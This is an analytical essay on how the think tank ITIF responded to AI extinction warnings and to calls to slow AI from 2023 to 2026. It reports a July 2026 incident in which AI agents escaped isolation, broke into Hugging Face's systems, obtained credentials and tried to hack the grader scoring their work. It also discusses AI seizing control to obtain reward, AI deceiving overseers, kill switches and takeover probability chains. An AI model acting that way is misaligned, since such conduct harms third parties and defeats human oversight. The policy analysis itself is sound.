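ITIF could say that fear of generative AI has not yet passed its peak. Grady and Castro put generative AI in the Rising Panic stage in 2023 and wrote that it was "not yet at the height of hysteria". Half of American adults still don't use chatbots, and the fear of recorded music lasted for decades. Grady and Castro also allowed for "micropanics" after the peak, when a scandal or a new feature briefly frightens people again, and ITIF could also say that Gallup's 2026 figures reflect one of these.

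The polls don't refute this reply, but only because the cycle still has no time limit, as in 2015. Because the cycle also allows for micropanics, it is consistent with falling, rising or level fear, so lawmakers can't use it to predict which will occur. The reply also extends the wait for legislation by however long the peak lasts. And it weakens the proposed mechanism, because ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer product, so if familiarity reduces fear, this fear should have been among the fastest to fade on record.

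ITIF could partly fix the problem by committing to a specific prediction in advance, such as that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI will fall below 40% once three-quarters of Americans use chatbots. It came close in 2016, when it predicted that concern about newer technologies would be lower if Pew repeated its privacy survey in a few years. The 2023 report gives no such figure or date.

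A more plausible defence is that AI keeps changing. People in 2026 are reacting to systems that can do far more than the ChatGPT of 2023, so they may have got used to the old product while the new one started the cycle again. That would explain why concern has stayed level for three years. But it would also mean that experience with one generation of AI does little to reassure people about the next, and the signatories of the pause letter were worried about later generations.

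## ITIF's answers to the extinction warnings of 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not ask for a pause, a law or any other specific measure. According to Fortune (2023), the organisers wanted to "open up discussion" of how to prepare.

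More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the extinction statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Stuart Russell, who had debated Atkinson in 2015, also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

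In 2016 Atkinson attributed such warnings to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". Ignorance was a poor explanation for the 2023 warnings from people who had designed AI systems or ran the companies that sold them. They could still be mistaken, and the executives could have commercial motives, but ITIF needed an argument about the danger itself.

### Moschella's reply

David Moschella, a non-resident senior fellow at ITIF who used to run research at the market analysts IDC, replied on 15 June in ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023). He began with the word "mitigate", which he wrote is what people do to a problem they can't get rid of. He found it odd that so many scientists thought AI was as pressing and permanent a threat as viruses and atomic bombs.

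Moschella thought the comparisons of AI to pandemics and nuclear war were both misleading. He argued that a virus is something to contain or eradicate, whereas AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He also considered the response to Covid-19 a poor model, since treatment supplies were missing, national decisions were chaotic and the main health agencies performed badly. He asked whether anyone wanted similarly powerful organisations to oversee AI. On nuclear war, he argued that AI isn't primarily a military technology and that mutual assured destruction has long kept the risk down, because each side knows that the other could still destroy it after a first strike. He expected AI-guided missiles and drones to become part of that calculation without changing it much.

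He preferred a comparison with climate change. Like fossil fuels, AI is widely used and brings great benefits along with real and potential harms, and he expected the harms to build up over time. Decades of climate warnings, scientific panels and summits had led to gradual changes in business and society. He thought a similarly gradual response to AI was "the best and most likely path forward".

Most of Moschella's argument doesn't address the sentence he was answering. The signatories ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, and two dangers can deserve equal attention without working in the same way. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the pandemic comparison in the press release. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19, and that he wanted institutions in place before AI caught everyone off guard. Moschella's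 account of missing supplies and chaotic decisions is a good argument for preparing early.

The climate comparison assumes that the danger would grow slowly enough for people to correct it as they went along, which is the point in dispute. Russell had used the same comparison at ITIF's 2015 debate to argue against waiting.

### Twelve fears, taken one at a time

Moschella then divided the fear of AI into twelve parts and answered each one, on the theory that AI "becomes less scary" when people deal with specific threats separately.

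| Fear | Moschella's answer |
| --- | --- |
| AI will eliminate millions of jobs | Ageing countries with weak productivity should welcome automation, and fears of the end of work have always been wrong |
| AI is biased | Better data can correct it, and machines will prove less biased than people |
| AI is unaccountable and unexplainable | Organisations that use it will have to answer for it, whether or not anyone can explain its output |
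| AI will destroy privacy | Surveillance is a political choice, and legislation should protect privacy |
| AI will increase inequality | Only time will tell, but cheap and open-source systems are spreading |
| Deepfakes will undermine trust | AI can help detect them, and people will become more sceptical |
| Autonomous weapons will destabilise international relations | Governments can set up hot lines and agree on conventions, as they did for landmines and chemical weapons |
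| Hostile powers will dominate through AI | Researchers share so much that no country is likely to keep a decisive lead |
| AI lacks human values | Developers can build values into many systems, though people will disagree about whose |
| General AI will soon surpass humans | It won't for a very long time, if ever |
| AI will diminish human worth | People still want to beat each other at chess |
| AI will go rogue and take control | This is science fiction |

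The method works well for most of the list. A school can deal with AI-written essays by testing students in an offline room, and a legislature can pass a privacy law, without first settling what machines will be able to do in thirty years. Some of the answers also involve a lot of government action. For example, the weapons conventions that Moschella offers as a model are international law.

It works worst for the last item, which is the closest to what the signatories had warned about. Moschella gave it two sentences, saying there was little evidence that humans "would not remain in ultimate control". At first he thought the signatories must be seeing something he didn't, but when he followed their public appearances he heard only familiar fears, including a surprising amount about student plagiarism. That is a fair complaint about how they presented their case. But Russell had explained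 the problem of badly specified goals at an ITIF event eight years earlier, and Moschella does not answer it in his essay.

Splitting the subject up also hides how the parts combine. The argument about loss of control concerns a system that nobody can fully explain, lacks reliable human values and is more capable than people. Moschella put these in three separate rows, but answers that work for each one separately can fail when all three are true of the same machine. For example, holding a company responsible for a system it can't explain is a sensible rule as long as the company and the courts can still act after something goes wrong.

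Moschella wanted governments to be patient, apply existing laws first and find out over time which uses of AI needed more than that. "Right now, we would just be guessing," he wrote. According to the summary of his essay on ITIF's page for his series, *Defending Digital*, innovation should proceed "unless serious problems suddenly emerge". That condition fits poorly with the climate comparison, because gradual adjustment is least useful against a sudden problem.

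### Omaar's statement to the Senate forum

ITIF took a more careful position six months later. On 6 December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held the eighth of their AI Insight Forums, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at ITIF, took the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to describe how it might happen. Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, distinguished three routes:

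- In an accident, developers unwittingly build a system that doesn't share human values, and it launches military weapons or refuses to launch them.
- In a case of misuse, terrorists or a rogue state use advanced AI to get information on designing a pathogen that could cause mass death.
- In a structural disruption, AI makes the world less stable without a malfunction or a malicious user. A system that could assess an enemy's ability to retaliate might upset mutual assured destruction and make nuclear war much more likely.

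In June, Moschella had relied on mutual assured destruction to argue that AI would change little in military affairs. Omaar's third route is a way AI might undermine that deterrent.

She objected mainly to the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used for superintelligence in the *Financial Times* that April. She wrote that critics of genetic engineering and artificial insemination had also accused scientists of playing God. In her view, such metaphors convey a story more than facts, play down the benefits, and suggest that arrogant scientists will bring on an apocalypse. She compared the phrase to the "God machine", a nickname for the Large Hadron Collider, which some people had feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

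Omaar was right that religious language makes it harder to discuss the risk calmly. But the one-sentence statement in May contained none, and Omaar herself used "God-like AI" to define all three of her routes. The wording also has little to do with how likely any of those routes is.

She then conceded, as Moschella had not, that some experts warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI) while others dismissed the warnings, and that policymakers were "unable to know which group is right about the future". They would therefore have to deal with the potential risks. That is a sensible conclusion when experts disagree, and it is hard to reconcile with ITIF's advice seven months earlier that lawmakers should wait for the panic to pass.

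Omaar wanted first to understand the threats better. Others had proposed an international panel like the one on climate change, but she worried that it would reach only a "brittle consensus", because research on AI safety was so new. She instead proposed a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, modelled on the SETI Institute, a non-profit that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. The SAGI Institute would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, watch for the first system to pass them and plan whom to notify. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it.

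An agreed definition and a set of tests would be useful, if only for checking forecasts like Moschella's. The comparison with aliens is flawed because astronomers can only listen for a signal, while a company chooses whether to build an AGI. The institute would raise the alarm after the company had built it. Omaar's plan would also leave technical safety research to others, so an alarm might come before anyone knew how to control the system.

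### What the other participants told the senators

Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed with ITIF that the AI systems of 2023 did not threaten human existence. He was worried about their successors, as he explained in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). Once researchers automate a task such as chess, machines soon do it better than any human, and he expected the same for scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.

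Bourgon said that developers "grow" modern AI more than they build it. They write a learning algorithm, which produces trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will try to do. People have driven many other species to extinction without hostility, because their goals conflicted. He thought human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving this problem. He asked for federal licensing of the most advanced AI, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build such systems until scientists agreed it was safe.

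Bengio (2023) was less certain. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he admitted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers haven't reproduced in a laboratory, but he called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". One reason he gave was that developers train AI by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour, but can't verify which goals the system learns. A capable system might learn to pursue the reward itself, and take control from its operators so that it could supply its own.

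Moschella had said developers could build values into many systems, but Bengio told the senators that nobody yet knew how to do so reliably. He also pointed out that an AI able to design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it were bad at other things. An institute that watched only for AGI could miss such a system.

In a footnote to *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) answered the charge that such warnings are science fiction. He wrote that "competence is the problem", as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program, whereas films such as *Terminator* are about machines that unexpectedly become conscious. He gave social media as an early, simple example of a badly chosen goal. Companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. More intelligent systems could also deceive people and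 prevent them from interfering. Russell did not claim to know when AGI would arrive, but he thought it far better to prepare too early than too late.

Bengio and Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. Bengio would have required the proof before developers finished training the most dangerous ones. The two professors disagreed with ITIF about who had the burden of proof as well as about the size of the risk, because Moschella expected the people raising the alarm to produce compelling evidence of danger.

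Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI is safe, so a strict version of the professors' rule would in effect ban the strongest systems, and the public would lose any benefits they could have brought. Russell accepted that "safe" was too vague and suggested starting with a few forbidden acts, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Moschella's rule does very little harm if the warnings are wrong, but if they are right, the evidence he asked for may arrive too late to use.

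Two participants were closer to ITIF's side. One of them, the venture capitalist Casado (2023), argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data" and risked causing a panic. He feared that the resulting rules would restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and so protect large companies from competition and help China catch up. These are real dangers, but he also told the senators that the industry had now solved the "black box" problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. The statements by Bengio, Russell and Bourgon made clear that it had not.

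Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, made the better case against the warnings because he showed his reasoning. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) said he could see no plausible path from AI to extinction, then worked through a hypothetical one. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over a century. He put the chance that the other leading systems would fail to notice or stop it, and the chance that the rogue system would gain the means to kill everyone, at less than 1 in 100 each. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

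Ng said that the figures were only an illustration and that his assumptions were debatable. The method is still valuable because critics can see exactly where they disagree. Someone who gave each step a probability of 1 in 10 would get 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher than Ng's figure. In a world of eight billion people, that would raise the expected loss from 800 lives to eight million.

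The second step is probably the weakest. Ng treated the other AI systems as guards, but companies train their systems in similar ways, so the rest might share a flaw that made one go rogue. The guards would then be much more likely to fail when people needed them.

Ng also asked the government to fund agencies to work out realistic risk scenarios and estimate the odds of each, and to make the largest AI platforms more transparent. Like Omaar, he doubted the warnings but wanted officials to investigate them. He opposed regulating AI models by their size, which he compared to regulating electric motors by their horsepower. He thought the law should instead cover the products that contain the motor, such as blenders, cars or weapons. The comparison suits most uses of AI, but an AI model, unlike a motor, might copy itself out of the laboratory before anyone has put it into a product.

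### The 2024 book

Atkinson, ITIF's president, was less cautious than Omaar. He submitted *Rob Atkinson Statement* to a Senate forum that year, writing about jobs but also mentioning the pause letter. "It's as if a collective panic has swept a large share of 'experts,'" he told the senators.

In May 2024 he and Moschella published *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, a book on 40 supposed myths about technology that grew out of Moschella's essays. ITIF's *New Book Debunks 40 Myths About Privacy, Jobs, AI* (2024) says they found technology's effect on society "overwhelmingly positive". The description of a podcast interview in ITIF's *Is Technology a Force for Good or Evil?* (2024) lists the charges they reject, starting with destroying privacy and spreading misinformation and ending with the charge that technology "even threatens the human race".

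ITIF has a strong case on the overall record, since few people would give up the technology of the last 200 years. But the average effect of past technologies is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster.

In *Busting Tech Myths* (Tews 2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, Atkinson said that China had no such myths about AI and no "elite class of AI scientists" asking to slow it down. He was at least partly wrong, because professors from Chinese universities had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. They had not asked for a slowdown, but they shared the fear that Atkinson described as a Western weakness. He also called the pace of technological change "incredibly slow", citing American labour productivity. That figure covers the whole economy over about 15 years, so it can't show how fast AI is improving.

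### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which gave ITIF a specific proposal to argue about. The bill was meant to make developers of frontier AI guard against catastrophes, whether their systems went rogue or people used them to build weapons. Other states were legislating against misinformation, abuse or discrimination by AI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that none of those efforts had caused as much controversy as SB 1047.

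The California bill applied mainly to models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), a developer could certify that a model was not dangerous, but only before training it and at the risk of a perjury charge. Otherwise the developer had to complete nine steps, which included making sure it could promptly shut down every copy of the model and following all relevant guidance from federal and state agencies, standards bodies and the industry. ITIF preferred national standards and praised the new federal AI Safety Institute.

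That June, Castro and Thierer signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) to the legislature. The signatories objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, which they thought would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. They also criticised a new cost threshold of $100 million, arguing that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor could escape the law entirely by training a model six months later.

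These are serious objections, whether or not the bill's supporters had panicked. ITIF quoted researchers who said it was very hard to predict which capabilities would emerge, and concluded that developers couldn't reasonably certify a model before training. But Bengio had already given the senators this unpredictability as a reason to oversee the largest projects from the start, saying that people often don't know the properties of an advanced system before they build it. If ITIF is right that capabilities are so hard to predict, Moschella had little basis for promising "plenty of time" to prepare.

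Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In ITIF's *Governor Newsom’s Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), Castro said the bill's safety measures lacked "an evidence-based foundation". He preferred narrow laws, such as those Newsom had just signed on deepfakes, and asked Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

In 2025 California adopted SB 53, a milder law than SB 1047. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. Frontier developers must report any catastrophic safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within one day if lives are in danger.

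ITIF's affiliate liked much of California's AI safety law. In *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar (2025) called incident reporting "vital" and wrote that the same provisions in a federal law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress". She thought the revenue threshold penalised companies for their size and the computing threshold missed smaller but capable models. Her main objection was that a state had passed the law. She predicted that other states would copy the idea but change the details, and that companies would have to comply with conflicting rules.

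Omaar's position was very different from the one in Moschella's essay. She now treated catastrophic risk as a proper subject for legislation and argued mostly about which government should legislate. She had a good reason to prefer Congress, since California can't police how people in other states use AI.

Omaar also expected the law to make a federal compromise harder, because Republicans would define their position against it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives some evidence against this. It finds that the frontier-AI laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, and that their main elements are already an inspiration for a possible federal bill. The states may still differ in the details, as she predicted, and Congress has not yet passed a law to replace theirs.

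## ITIF's answer to the 2026 calls to slow AI development

The argument about extinction resumed in September 2026, and this time the heads of the leading AI companies were among those asking for slower development. Daniel Castro, by then ITIF's president, answered them within days. His reply contains much less about the history of panics than the 2023 report, and more about what would have to happen before an AI could kill everyone.

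### A resignation, an estimate and an essay

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He says AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Coxon had spent about three years in AI research, including roughly four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his equity would have vested, and said he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. His post drew more than 150 million views.

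Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, disagreed. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans.

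Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

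Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make each new model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

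Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon said that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Castro also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a supporter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more. On 3 September they had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

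### An old warning and a new number

Castro replied on 16 September in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He began by noting that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement of 2023, and that Musk had talked about summoning the demon in 2014. He thought their expertise was worth considering but their position "hardly new", except for the 10% figure.

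He was right that the fear was old, but the number was not new either. Axios notes that Hinton had already put the risk at 10% to 20% and Musk at up to 20%, and that in 2025 Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Nate Soares had used 5% as a hypothetical at ITIF's 2015 debate.

Amodei had held the same fear for years, but he was not simply repeating himself, because his advice changed with the evidence and the technology. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve their alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the systems were dangerous enough to need more time and advanced enough for that time to be useful for studying them.

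Castro then asked where the 10% came from. He wrote that no AI system has ever become a self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating humans, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. He added that no one has an empirical model that converts today's capabilities into a probability of extinction. Both points are correct. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement, and he presented it as one. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Fortune (2026) carried a complaint similar to Castro's from a journalist who thought the situation grave but wanted Coxon to supply more information and "receipts".

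However, the lack of past cases from which to calculate a frequency doesn't make the probability low. Engineers estimate how likely a new type of reactor is to fail before any has failed, using tests, the behaviour of its parts and experience with similar machines. Their estimate may be poor, but an estimate of nearly zero would need just as much support. Castro mostly claims only that nobody has shown extinction to be likely. But lawmakers have to act on some estimate, and they are making one if they treat the risk as too small to justify slowing down.

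Research on forecasting gives a better reason to distrust the 10%. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field. Accuracy also falls quickly with time, and the essay treats forecasts more than ten years ahead as almost useless for policy. Hubinger's forecast is right at that limit. These are fair reasons to discount his figure, but they don't show by how much, and even a tenth of his minimum would be a 1% chance that everyone dies.

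### The chain of assumptions

The centre of Castro's reply is a list of things that would all have to happen before AI caused human extinction:

1. An AI system becomes vastly more capable than today's.
2. It acquires or develops objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and access to resources.
4. Humans fail to detect or contain what it does.
5. It overcomes whatever technical, institutional or physical constraints remain.

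Castro wrote that researchers had demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but that there was little evidence the whole chain would occur in the real world. He gave no probabilities, so his list shows only that extinction by this route can't be more likely than the least likely step.

Multiplying the chances of the steps, as Andrew Ng did for the senators in 2023, gives the chance that all of them happen, provided each step's chance assumes that the earlier ones have happened. If every step has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%, and at 80% it is about 33%. Hubinger's 10% corresponds to roughly 63% per step, so a person who thinks each step is somewhat more likely than not will end up close to his figure. The number of steps therefore doesn't determine whether the danger is remote.

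Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, which makes a large difference to the last one. By then the system is already far more capable than present-day AI, has hostile objectives, commands resources and has escaped control. Its chance of overcoming every physical and institutional barrier would be much higher than that of a present-day AI, which is tiny. The last two steps also overlap, because a system that people have failed to contain has already overcome some of those barriers. Counting the same barriers twice makes the product of the probabilities too small.

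Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did assign probabilities to such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, giving each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

| Carlsmith's premise | His estimate |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act towards goals | 65% |
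| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over humans in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to the two premises he put at 40%, which concern how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could stop a failure from spreading. Setting both to 80% would raise the product to about 21%, and setting both to 10% would lower it to about 0.3%. Reasonable people can hold any of those views, so the product mostly reflects the estimator's prior beliefs about those two questions.

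Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this method also makes the estimate too low, an error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. Yudkowsky thinks that people forget how much surviving the early stages should raise the odds for the later ones, hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, and overlook other routes to the same result. Splitting each of Castro's five steps in two and giving all ten an 80% chance would lower the total from 33% to about 11%, even though the scenario is the same.

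The method still has some value despite Yudkowsky's criticism, because people who hear a story whole tend to make the opposite mistake. Psychologists have found that a detailed, vivid scenario can seem more probable than one of its own parts, though it never can be. Castro's remark that a frightening scenario is not evidence that it is likely helps correct this mistake.

The events of 2026 support some steps on the list more than others. Companies are deliberately working towards the first and third steps, because they hope to sell capable agents that act on their own. The July attack was a small example of agents pursuing an objective nobody wanted and escaping containment for a time, and Hugging Face's computers were not a controlled setting. Marcus's objection is strongest against the last step, because nobody has seen anything like it, and even the internet takeover that Amodei feared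 would leave nearly everyone alive.

The chain also covers only one kind of catastrophe. Axios lists people using AI to design biological weapons among researchers' fears, and that doesn't require an AI with hostile objectives. Hodan Omaar had included the same danger in ITIF's 2023 statement to the Senate forum. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the speed of progress and the July incident, and neither depends on Hubinger's 10% figure.

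### Whether progress makes AI safer

Castro also questioned the assumption that more capable AI is more dangerous. A more capable system could do more harm, he wrote, but it could also be better at recognising dangerous actions, following constraints and detecting attacks. Progress would also give researchers better tools, such as automated red-teaming, in which AI systems attack other systems to find their weaknesses, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Keeping AI less capable might therefore limit some risks but also hold back the tools for managing them.

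Amodei agrees with much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) wrote that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. But a system that is able to follow a constraint may not be disposed to follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used their skill to break the rules and target their grader.

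Slowing down would harm safety only if the next generation of models helped defenders more than it added to the danger, because safety researchers can keep using existing models as tools during a delay. Amodei called today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Castro was right that nobody has shown that growing capability inevitably makes AI harder to control, but nobody has shown the reverse either.

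Castro added that driverless cars still operate within carefully defined conditions and that household robots remain limited. He conceded that this doesn't make superintelligence impossible or distant. Robots' limits offer some reassurance about plans that require physical action, including the last step in his chain, but little about attacks carried out entirely on computers.

Castro's best argument is that delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook when one side is talking about extinction. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, saving eight million lives on average. If the same delay held back treatments that would have saved ten million, it would do more harm than good for people alive today. If it lowered the chance by a full percentage point, it would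 do them far more good than harm. Those who care about future generations would accept a longer delay. Neither Castro nor Amodei has made such a comparison, which would be more useful to lawmakers than another argument over whether 10% is the right figure.

ITIF's other main objection concerns China. In its statement on the Sanders–Casar bill, ITIF (2026) said that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the risk. Like the similar objection to the pause letter, this is an argument against acting alone, so it is weaker against Amodei's plan, which is partly an attempt to get China to agree. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little advantage.

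In November he still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, so he and ITIF agree about the bill's central demand. They disagree about the speed limits and slower pace he wants Congress to write into law.

### From waiting to testing

In 2023 ITIF advised lawmakers to pass no rules aimed at generative AI until the panic had ended. Public concern has not declined since, but ITIF has recommended a good deal of government action.

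In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, published in December, Castro (2025) called for incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems rather than a ban. He described the AI systems of the time as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". In April 2026, ITIF proposed that the federal government work with the leading AI laboratories on cyber defence, because their models had become good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In a May article summarised by ITIF (2026), Castro said "The cyber threat is real," but he wanted companies to use AI to defend themselves and opposed new controls on AI systems.

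Castro's September reply called for work on containment, monitoring and alignment, and for tests of dangerous capabilities. On 2 October, according to ITIF's list of his publications, he argued that antitrust law should let competing companies develop safety standards together. That would remove one legal obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan, though Castro was defending shared standards rather than an agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI.

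In November he described two possible alliances in Congress. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* lists pauses in development as part of the populist left and right's agenda, which he opposed. He preferred an agenda that included more federal money for AI safety research and support for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body. ITIF's support for a superintelligence center in 2026 contrasts with what ITIF's founder told a California commission in 2018, that even human-level AI was about as likely in the next century as an asteroid destroying the Earth.

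The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026), which David Kertai published two days after Castro's reply, is the most practical example of the new approach. Several politicians wanted AI companies to maintain a switch that the government could order them to use in an emergency. Kertai accepted that reliable emergency controls are important, but pointed out that hackers would try to seize a remote switch or send false orders, and that a developer may be unable to shut down a model that other people have downloaded.

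He used the July attack to show the limits of an off switch. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their isolation controls, reached the internet and obtained credentials. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 16 July, and OpenAI did not publicly identify them as its own until four days later. Turning off the model might have stopped further attacks, but OpenAI still had to revoke credentials, rebuild infrastructure and improve its monitoring.

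Kertai looked at a real failure and asked whether the proposed law would have helped, which is a much better way to argue than calling the supporters of kill switches Luddites. He shows convincingly that a switch would not be enough. He is less convincing when he suggests that the government may not need a separate mechanism because developers can already intervene. An official order would matter most when a developer is slow to notice a problem or unwilling to act, and the delay in July is a reason to plan for such cases.

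ITIF has changed only part of its position. It had supported safety research since 2016, and it has opposed slowing AI down throughout. But it now treats misbehaving AI agents as a present problem for engineers and officials, whereas Robert Atkinson had compared AI to shovels and tractors. Taking that problem seriously before the public has calmed down is sensible, and it is the opposite of what the 2023 report recommended. ITIF still uses some of its older language. The day after his September reply, Castro published an op-ed in National Review called "Don't Sacrifice American Capitalism to AI Anxiety".

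### Panic or diversion

Other writers used the panic argument more bluntly that autumn. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden compared Coxon's warning to the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. He thought companies should restrain themselves voluntarily, and noted that President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Michael Lind (2026) also dismissed the alarm in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, but he was sceptical of self-regulation, because most of the successful examples come from industries that can do the public relatively little harm. He preferred to rely on existing law, modified where necessary.

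Lind also argued that "there is no 'one' AI", only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, defence and other fields. Like Andrew Ng's comparison to electric motors, this fits most of what AI does. It doesn't fit the July attack, because the agents that broke into another company were working on a task that a grader was scoring, not serving any of those fields.

Some critics of the executives wanted more regulation. Paul Barrett, in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), called the warnings a "misdirection play" that hides the companies' reluctance to regulate themselves and holds off government oversight. He argued that by demanding national and global rules, chief executives distract from what they could do alone. In Barrett's view, if Amodei believes the industry must slow down, he should slow down Anthropic. Barrett wanted Congress to start with dangers that already exist, such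 as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, partly to prepare for more drastic measures.

Anthropic's later conduct gives this criticism some support. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei can answer that he asked for coordination because a company that slows down alone is passed by its rivals. The acceleration is a reason to want binding rules instead of promises, but it is little evidence of how large the danger is, since a company in a race might speed up even if its leaders were afraid.

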